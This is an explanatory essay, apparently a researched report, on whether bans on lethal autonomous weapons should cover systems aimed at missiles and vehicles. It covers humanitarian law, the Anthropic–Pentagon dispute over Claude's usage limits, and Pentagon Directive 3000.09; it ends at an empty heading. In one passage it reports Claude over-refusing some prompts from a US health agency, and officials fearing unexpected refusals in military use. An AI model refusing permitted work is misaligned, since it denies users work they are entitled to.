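# Whether a ban on lethal autonomous weapons should cover systems aimed at munitions and vehicles

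## What counter-materiel weapons are, and how they kill people

Autonomous weapon systems select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Campaigners and many governments want a treaty that bans at least some of them, and some AI developers refuse to let their models power the lethal ones. Most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces use today are counter-materiel systems, which are intended to attack equipment ("materiel" in military usage) such as missiles, radars and warships, rather than people. Public debate is mostly about weapons that hunt people, but counter-materiel systems can also kill people, and there is disagreement about whether a ban on lethal autonomous weapons should cover them.

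Two weapons show how wide the category is. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. According to *MK 15* (2021), a U.S. Navy fact sheet, the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire on a target on its own, and then assess whether it has destroyed it. An anti-ship missile has nobody aboard. Ukrainian units also send small fixed-wing drones, such as the American-made Hornet, along Russian supply roads to find trucks and crash into them. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the First Corps Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard, says that such a drone can recognise a type of target and attack it with no operator involved, but that the unit's policy leaves the decision to the operator. Without that policy, the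 drone would attack enemy equipment by itself, as the Phalanx does, even though the truck it hits has a driver.

Even this contrast is slightly too simple, because the Phalanx also engages aircraft, helicopters and fast boats, which may have people aboard.

### From activation to strike

*Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper from the British non-profit Article 36, draws its basic distinction between weapons that apply force to a "where and when" and weapons that apply force to a "what". A gunner who fires a shell chooses the place and time of the strike. When someone lays a mine or launches a truck-hunting drone, they choose a type of target, and the place and time of the strike depend on what the sensors detect.

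A person chooses an area, a period and a kind of target, then activates the weapon by launching it or switching it on. The weapon then searches for targets with sensors, which may detect heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, the sensor pattern that represents the target, and attacks if they match. A spring can make this comparison in a landmine, while a drone needs a computer and a camera.

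The target profile stands in for the intended target and rarely matches it exactly. Article 36 gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that might explode under anything pressing down with more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine that might explode under anything above 150. Neither threshold is specific to soldiers or tanks. A profile based on engine heat also matches both armoured vehicles and any civilian cars on the same road. A designer can narrow the profile, but then the weapon won't respond to some real targets. A broader profile includes more of them but also more of everything else, so the user has to compensate by restricting where the weapon operates.

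Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, points out that older systems such as the Patriot air-defence missile run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given shot. Newer systems that use machine learning derive their target profiles from examples, and their designers cannot reliably predict how they will respond to inputs unlike those examples.

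A human first decides whether to activate the weapon. After that, the weapon may require a person's approval for each attack, which is how the Azov officer describes the unit's practice. A weapon used that way is not acting autonomously in the sense defined above. If it instead attacks unless someone stops it, it is operator-supervised. The ICRC finds that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene; mines are the main exception. Where nobody can intervene, the remaining safeguard is a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon after a set time.

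A human supervisor needs a working radio link and enough time to think. Jamming cuts the link, and an incoming missile may not leave enough time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which distrusts human supervision at high speed, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, but would exempt time-critical defensive systems. The exemption matters because a gun like the Phalanx has to work in the conditions where a supervisor can do least.

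Outsiders often cannot tell where in this sequence the human was. Many drones in Ukraine use AI only for the "last mile", steering onto a target that a pilot has already picked, and the ICRC does not count that as an autonomous weapon. Some drones use AI for more than this. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says that the Hornet can pick out a Russian truck or armoured vehicle with no connection to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI remains unclear. Videos of the strikes show a red square around a truck and then the dive, but the square would look the same whether a person or the software had chosen the truck.

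### Four ways of dying

A weapon aimed at an object can kill the target's crew, bystanders near it, people in something the weapon mistakes for its target, or people hit by debris or stray fire.

Attacks on crewed vehicles should be expected to kill crew. In BBC News' *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (2026), the broadcaster's verification team confirmed footage, all published within a week, of at least 14 incidents in which the Ukrainian military targeted vehicles carrying food, fuel and ammunition. A moving truck has at least a driver in it, whatever the target profile describes. There is weaker evidence of such deaths when no human chose the target. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, relays a New Scientist article about a Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut some two years earlier. The drones lost contact with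 their operators on entering a set area, then searched and attacked on their own, and the Ukrainians later found wrecked vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. The account relies on the word of a drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, and does not establish whether the soldiers died in the vehicles.

The best-documented bystander deaths occurred on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes how a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Human operators had programmed it to reach the station, but once close, it selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. Its developers had trained it to recognise such tanks but not to look for people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation,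 reports that Ukrainian experts judged the drone autonomous because it had a camera but no antenna, none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting, and investigators could read the target types in the unencrypted code of its onboard computer.

The evidence comes from one side of the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones. I would not put much weight on these doubts, because the physical details are specific. The bigger problem is deciding how much to blame autonomy. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. People were likely to be near those objects whether a person or software steered the drone.

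Misidentification means treating a civilian, friendly or harmless object as the intended target. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similarly shaped trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. The enemy will also try to make its vehicles harder to identify. Russian crews have painted trucks with white zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls to confuse Ukrainian drones, as photographs in The War Zone show.

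People misidentify targets too, which matters when comparing them with autonomous weapons. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets in March 2026 to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences; all six crew members survived. Two days later, Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the missiles, which would make this a case of human error rather than a failure of an automated weapon.

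Falling debris can kill people even when the target is uncrewed and correctly identified. Associated Press' *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1* (2026) reports that pieces of an intercepted drone killed a Yemeni and injured two other people in Saudi Arabia's Taif province in September 2026. Associated Press' *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (2026) reports that a regional governor on the Russian side attributed six deaths and 40 injuries in a small Black Sea town to debris from Ukrainian drones. Wreckage falls in the same way whether a person or a machine chose to fire. Rounds that miss their target can also kill people when they land, and a Phalanx can fire 4,500 rounds a minute.

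### How the law sorts these deaths

International humanitarian law, the treaties and custom that govern fighting, treats some of these deaths differently from others, and a few of its terms are necessary here.

- Distinction is the rule that attackers must always tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
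- A combatant is, broadly, a member of a warring party's armed forces other than medics and chaplains, whom the enemy may attack unless he or she is surrendering, wounded or otherwise defenceless.
- A civilian is anyone outside the armed forces, whom nobody may attack except while he or she takes a direct part in the fighting.
- A military objective is an object that, by its nature, location, purpose or use, contributes effectively to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage at the time.
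- Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, including checking the target, choosing suitable weapons and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Killing a tank's crew is usually lawful. The deaths of bystanders, or of people under falling debris, count as incidental harm if the target itself was lawful. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that the attacker should expect to cause excessive incidental harm. These rules also apply to defensive interceptors, because the law's definition of an "attack" includes violence in defence. If the attacker misidentified a vehicle or aircraft, the lawfulness of killing the people inside depends largely on what the attacker did beforehand to check the target.

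Autonomy makes all of this harder to apply because time can pass between activation and strike. A tank remains a military objective throughout, but a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is one only while the army is using it. Because the user does not know which object will trigger the weapon, or when, the ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active.

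### Four reasons for a ban, and how far each one reaches

Advocates of a ban on lethal autonomy give four main reasons, usually together. But the reasons do not all support banning the same counter-materiel weapons.

Unreliability is the most practical reason for a ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation give the example of a recognition model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform badly over Russia or Germany without any warning. Enemy hacking and deception cause further errors. Some experts whom Kramer cites reply that a weapon able to examine its target may be safer than a shell or an unguided bomb, which cannot. If unreliability is the reason, the ban should depend on a weapon's error rate and where it is used. It would cover a weapon that recognises trucks poorly on a busy road and an unreliable interceptor near an airport, but might not cover a well-tested gun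 on the open sea. The ban would cover fewer weapons as engineering improved.

The moral objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Stop Killer Robots argues in *Targeting people* (2023) that it is wrong for people to be "sensed, processed and targeted as patterns of data". Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes how sensors would detect contours, features or gestures that serve as proxies for a human being. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises the ICRC's discussions on ethics, in which the corresponding worries are the loss of human agency and of human dignity. This objection gives no reason to ban a gun that shoots at missiles, even if the debris sometimes kills people. It is harder to apply to weapons that target crewed vehicles. When a drone hits a truck, one can say that the software reduced only the truck to data. One can also say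 that whoever launched the drone knew there would be a driver, and that a machine's match determined which driver died. I think the second description is at least as accurate as the first, though it does not show that killing a driver this way is as grave a wrong as targeting a person directly.

The worry about responsibility is that when no human picked the particular target, there may be nobody who is properly responsible for the result. The ICRC insists that the people who plan and launch an attack remain accountable for it, and treats the practical difficulty of holding them to account as a separate issue. On this reasoning, the kind of target matters less than whether an identifiable person could foresee the harm and prevent it. An unsupervised interceptor that shoots down an airliner therefore raises the full problem, while a weapon that attacks trucks raises less of it if a person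 actually supervises it.

The risk of escalation, or of losing control more generally, applies most widely because it doesn't depend on anyone being killed. An autonomous strike on another state's unmanned radar could start or widen a war. Americans for Responsible Innovation judges the risk highest where communications have failed and no one can recall the weapon, which is also where armed forces most want autonomy. The usual ranking of weapons aimed at people as more dangerous than those aimed at objects may even be reversed here, since a mistaken attack on an empty early-warning radar could threaten peace more than one on a single soldier.

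Anyone drafting a ban therefore has to decide what makes a weapon "lethal". A design-based test classifies a weapon by what it was built to attack, so a ban on weapons that target people would cover neither the Phalanx nor the truck-hunting drone. An effect-based test classifies a weapon by whom it can foreseeably harm in use. This test would cover the drone if it hunts trucks with drivers, while coverage of the Phalanx would depend on what is flying nearby and who is below.

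## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the missile-defence exceptions

In the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had to work out whether its ban on autonomous weapons covered weapons that shoot at objects. Its customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), wanted the ban removed. The Pentagon's negotiator argued mainly from cases where the target was an object, such as a missile in flight or a swarm of drones, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to exempt those cases. Their relationship still broke down, and the two sides were in court for the rest of 2026.

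### The restriction and the demand to drop it

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), gives the most detailed account of what followed. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to a declaration that Lin quotes.

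In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

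### What Amodei said about the missile

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon, mostly with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports how Michael described his method on a podcast in March. He would raise a scenario, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile, and Anthropic would offer an exception for it. He would then raise a drone swarm, and Anthropic would offer another. After three months he concluded that "exceptions doesn't work".

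The missile scenario came out of an argument over Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defence programme, which would put American weapons in space. Michael assumed the United States might have 90 seconds to respond. In an interview with the online magazine Pirate Wires, he said it would be impractical to station people in orbit to see, target and shoot a missile in that time. AI might also have to tell a warhead from a decoy and pick a weapon to suit the trajectory. He said Anthropic was amenable on this point.

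Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about one conversation. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, places it in early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile, the meeting takes place in January, and a defence official paraphrases Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

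Anthropic's spokesman called the accusation "patently false". He told Albergotti that every draft the company had proposed "would enable our models to support missile defense and similar uses".

Michael later said under oath, in a declaration that Judge Lin quotes, that the meeting took place on 4 December and that Anthropic's leaders told him the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of its red lines. The quoted passage doesn't mention missiles. Michael also says that Anthropic offered an exception for the hypersonic missile, so both sides now agree that the company was willing to permit missile defence. They may remember different parts of the conversation. Amodei could have mentioned a phone call as a way to clear a use that the contract had not foreseen, and Michael could have understood it as the plan for a missile attack. No transcript has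 come out to settle the question. Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

Michael's emails suggest a missile-defence exemption would not have satisfied him. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and writing that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons.

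### Refusal and blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account that the government has not disputed. He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Albergotti reports that Amodei repeated at the meeting that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

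On 26 February Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request" and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the letter confirming its designation the same day.

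Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One statute, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In the case under that statute, Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and had no reasonable basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. She wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor but not to impose these measures. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

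The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function. No bad motive is needed, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use.

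The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would take the case because it had overturned rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, one designation is void, the other is in force, and the petition is pending.

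Neither court had to decide which weapons the restriction covered or whether it was a good one. But the judges' remarks at the hearing overlapped oddly with Amodei's position. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's worry that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". If Claude is too unpredictable to keep on the Pentagon's networks, it is surely too unpredictable to fire weapons without supervision. According to Lin, the government has also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the same worry applies to whatever replaces it.

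### Which weapons the words cover

In the February statement, Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. This definition doesn't depend on what the target is or whether anyone is inside it. The usage policy's phrase was "lethal autonomous warfare", which adds a condition about killing, so a counter-materiel weapon could meet Amodei's definition but fall outside the policy's wording.

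An interceptor in orbit that picks out a warhead and fires within 90 seconds, with nobody able to step in, meets both conditions of Amodei's definition. Anthropic seems to have read it that way. People who knew its thinking told Albergotti that it had offered an exception for missile defence, which would have been unnecessary if the rule didn't cover such systems. If an officer watches the system and can stop it, the human is not out of the loop "entirely", so an operator-supervised gun like the Phalanx probably falls outside the definition even when it shoots at the same missile.

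The interceptor is a harder case under the policy's wording. The target missile has no crew, so the interceptor isn't lethal under a test based on design. Under a test based on effects, its status depends on whether anyone is underneath, and usually nobody is when the interception happens in space. But the word "warfare" describes an activity, so it could cover a model that runs a battle without controlling any one weapon. Lin quotes no definition that would settle this.

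The drone swarm is ambiguous because Michael did not say whose swarm it was. If the weapon had to shoot down an attacking swarm, the analysis is the same as for the missile, except that the shooting happens at low altitude, near friendly aircraft and above people. A swarm of American drones sent up to ram hostile ones would also select and engage targets by itself, so it would need an exception under Amodei's definition, which "missile defense and similar uses" might well provide. An American swarm that attacks troops on the ground would fall under both wordings, and there is no sign that Anthropic offered to allow that.

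The same vehicle-hunting drone can be partially or fully autonomous, depending on how it is used. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy. A Hornet whose operator approves each strike, as the Azov unit requires, fits that description. If the Hornet loses contact with its pilot, then finds a truck and attacks it, it is fully autonomous in Amodei's sense. It is also "lethal" in the ordinary sense, because whoever launches it expects the driver to die, but a government lawyer could still argue that the target was only the truck.

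The reported exceptions would not cover the truck-hunting drone, because destroying a supply lorry far behind the front is not meaningfully similar to missile defence. Anthropic offered to exempt a function, stopping incoming weapons, rather than all weapons aimed at objects.

### "Not reliable enough"

Amodei's main reason for the restriction was that today's frontier AI systems are, in his words, "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. In an email to Michael of 15 January, he said the company's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military operations. He did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to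 work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. By his account, the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

This argument also applies to counter-materiel weapons. A weapon can shoot down an airliner if its model misclassifies a radar track, just as it can hit an ambulance if the model misclassifies a camera image. Whether the intended target is a person or an object matters only so far as it changes how often the weapon errs, who gets hurt when it does, and what happens if it does not fire.

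An interceptor in orbit does well on most of these criteria. There are few bystanders in space, no human can do the job in 90 seconds, and a warhead that gets through could destroy a city. Even a mediocre model might be worth using if the alternative is no defence. Its worst mistake would probably be to destroy another country's satellite or rocket during a false alarm, which might start a war even if nobody died. A laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, which Michael suggested nobody could object to, would endanger anyone flying a helicopter into the base unless it could reliably tell a helicopter from a drone. The truck-hunting drone does worst, because its target has a driver, civilian trucks look much the same, and a human operator can usually make the decision as long as the radio link works.

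Michael defended the space interceptor in much the same terms, calling it low risk because it would operate in space, where "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". His argument is about likely harm, and it wouldn't apply to every weapon aimed at a machine.

An argument based on reliability also stops applying once the systems are reliable enough. Amodei limited his to "today" and named no error rate, test or outside evaluator for deciding when that point had been reached. One reader, commenting under a reposted copy of Anthropic's statement, called the weapons limit a "not wrong but early" position and predicted that the company would happily power such weapons once its models were good enough. This is a fair reading of the sentence about reliability. Counter-materiel uses would probably be the first to qualify, because engineers can test an interceptor against dummy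 missiles over an empty range far more easily than a weapon that has to recognise a surrendering soldier.

Amodei also gave reasons that better accuracy would not remove. He wrote that these weapons need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and making the model more accurate would provide neither. In a January 2026 essay, which Lin summarises, he called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Another commenter under the statement described a version of that fear. Soldiers can refuse to fire on their own people, and a dictator with autonomous weapons would need far fewer soldiers. Unreliability is a reason to restrict interceptors, though it may stop applying as models improve. The fear of repression would remain even with a perfectly reliable model, but it gives almost no reason to refuse an interceptor,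 because shooting down missiles does not help a government repress its people.

### The case against exceptions

Michael's objection deserves more credit than his insults might suggest (he wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex"). A list of exceptions can contain only what the negotiators thought of. If a contract bans autonomous weapons in general but permits missile defence and one kind of swarm defence, everything else stays forbidden until somebody amends the contract. An enemy will look for an attack that nobody planned for, so gaps in the list will tend to show up at the worst time. Michael said "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for, and nobody else can either. A gun has a handful of uses, but contractors can build a general-purpose model into almost anything, and each would have to know the supplier's limits.

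An official also argued in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that there was a large grey area around the banned uses, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate uses one at a time or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking something. The worry has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal that is a nuisance to a health agency could be fatal to a crew with 90 seconds to act. The D.C. Circuit accepted a legal version of the official's argument when it held that Hegseth could make a clean break and skip "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude".

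Michael's remark about defensive and offensive weapons also has some merit, because a battery that protects a base from missiles can also protect an invading armoured column. A contract that allowed "missile defense and similar uses" would have left a lot open to dispute.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Michael thinks the government, not individual companies, should have the final say on military uses. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but can't become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, likewise says that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not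 a tech company". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a programme's money, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier set its own limits, the country's defences would depend on what a few executives were all willing to permit.

### What can be said in reply

Unforeseen uses are a problem largely because exceptions are written one by one. A contract could instead exempt a class, such as weapons that fire only at uncrewed munitions already heading for a defended place. The exemption would then cover any weapon that fitted the description, even one that nobody had imagined in 2026. Anthropic's phrase "and similar uses" was a loose attempt at this, and bills that followed in Congress exempt materiel targets as a class. Michael said on the same podcast that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk,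 so he would have little ground to object that weapons can't be sorted in this way.

People would still dispute the limits of a class exemption, but they can also dispute the limits of "all lawful uses". Somebody has to judge whether an unsupervised strike on a truck is lawful, and having a Pentagon lawyer do it doesn't make the judgement easier. Michael's clause moves the case-by-case decisions inside the department, which makes them faster but gives outsiders less chance to object. Speed is useful in an emergency, but it is a poor reason to use the same procedure for weapons that the department has years to plan.

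Michael's scenarios also show only that a ban with no exemptions would be too broad. Shooting down a missile or an incoming drone is about the easiest autonomous attack to justify. It doesn't follow that the military should be free to use Claude to hunt trucks or people, which the "all lawful uses" clause would have permitted wherever the law allowed it. The Pentagon was inconsistent about whether it wanted this. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, while Pirate Wires reports that Michael did not deny wanting the capability.

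Anthropic's defenders can answer the charge of a veto by pointing out that refusing to sell something is different from stopping the buyer from having it. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the solution was "to cancel the contract". Anthropic also could not have cut off a missile defence halfway through an attack. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that it had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built safeguards into the models. These would leave some risk of refusals, but the department tests each new model before approving it.

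One weakness in these replies is that Anthropic had leverage as a supplier, whether or not it wanted any. In February 2026 Claude was among the only AI models cleared for classified work, and the official who spoke to Axios admitted that rivals were "just behind" for specialised government uses. The D.C. Circuit also noted that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, each of which Anthropic would train as it saw fit. But such leverage fades as competitors catch up, and the Pentagon had three of them ready to sign.

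The democratic argument is strongest as an argument for legislation. Hegseth issued the "any lawful use" rule by memorandum, and Congress never voted on it. Albergotti quotes a Lawfare article complaining that the terms for military AI were coming out of "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO" when Congress should have been setting them. Where the law doesn't address autonomous weapons, a clause permitting all lawful uses leaves the decision to the department that wants them. Amodei had made the same point about surveillance, much of which is legal only because the law has not been updated.

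The strength of Michael's argument against a company also depends on why the company refuses. A manufacturer that won't certify a part for a job it may fail at is not overruling an elected government, and the missile-defence exceptions are reasonably consistent with Anthropic refusing for that kind of reason. If Claude one day proves reliable enough to target trucks and Anthropic still refuses, it will be refusing on moral grounds. It would be entitled to do so, as anyone is entitled not to make weapons, but it could no longer cite its product's limits, and it would have to explain why its contracts should protect truck drivers more than the laws of war do.

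## The Pentagon's exemption for materiel targets and the bills that copy it

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has exempted some autonomous counter-materiel weapons from a review by senior officials. After the dispute with Anthropic, members of Congress introduced bills on military AI, several of which borrowed the directive's language, sometimes for a different purpose. The directive requires extra approvals for a weapon that doesn't qualify for the exemption, while the strictest bill would bar the military from having that weapon unless Congress approved it by name.

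### A review, not a ban

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest version of the directive known to be in force, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research under secretary. The officials must verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, and that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets".

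Paragraph 1.2.d lists the weapons that are exempt from this review. A weapon not on the list is not forbidden. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense, a defence news site. The Pentagon could field an unsupervised drone that hunts individual soldiers if the officials approved it and it passed legal review. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need".

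Exempt weapons still need a legal review, realistic testing and trained operators. The directive also calls for a written record of why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. But no senior official has to check the risks to non-targets, which for a counter-materiel weapon include bystanders and anyone in an aircraft or vehicle the weapon misidentifies.

It is hard to tell how much the exemption has mattered in practice. In 2019, at least six years after the exemption took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no weapon had needed one, or the deputy secretary had waived it. By January 2023 the department was declining to discuss specific weapons.

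### Which weapons skip it

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets to defend a staffed installation or a crewed platform, such as a ship.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets to defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations.
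- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

Mines fall outside the directive altogether.

The exemption for staffed installations and crewed platforms covers weapons like the Phalanx, and it has four conditions. One is operator supervision, which means the weapon is designed so that an operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive doesn't specify how many seconds the operator must have or how much damage is unacceptable. Because the condition concerns the weapon's design, a weapon could arguably still meet it after jamming has cut the operator off.

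The exemption also requires that the weapon attack materiel targets. The directive refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "materiel." The exemption does not distinguish crewed objects from uncrewed ones, so a cruise missile and a bomber with four people aboard both qualify as materiel targets.

The weapon must also be for local defence, and the attack it intercepts must be "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack, meaning roughly that it comes too fast, or with too many weapons at once, for a person to approve each shot. These two conditions limit the exemption most. They would exclude a drone that patrols a supply road looking for trucks, because nobody is attacking the drone's base and an operator usually has time to decide.

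The truck-hunting drone might also escape review as a semi-autonomous weapon. That exemption requires only that an operator has chosen the target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. It does not require the target to be materiel or the purpose to be defensive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of drones launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether drones that search for them one by one are still attacking the group the operator chose. On a generous reading they are, so a weapon that finds and attacks crewed vehicles by itself needs no senior review. This gap may matter more than the materiel exemption because it allows offensive use.

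The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also loose. It requires supervision and a materiel target, but the weapon need not be used for local defence or against a time-critical attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them so long as it didn't target humans, although the tanks would probably have humans inside.

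The usual argument for letting a ship's defensive gun fire by itself is that people on board will die if it waits. When the weapon protects a robot, the argument must rest on the value of the robot or its mission. That may sometimes be enough, such as when troops depend on the supplies it carries. But the directive sets fewer conditions for letting a weapon kill a tank crew to save a machine than for letting one fire to save a ship's crew.

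### From "humans" to "materiel"

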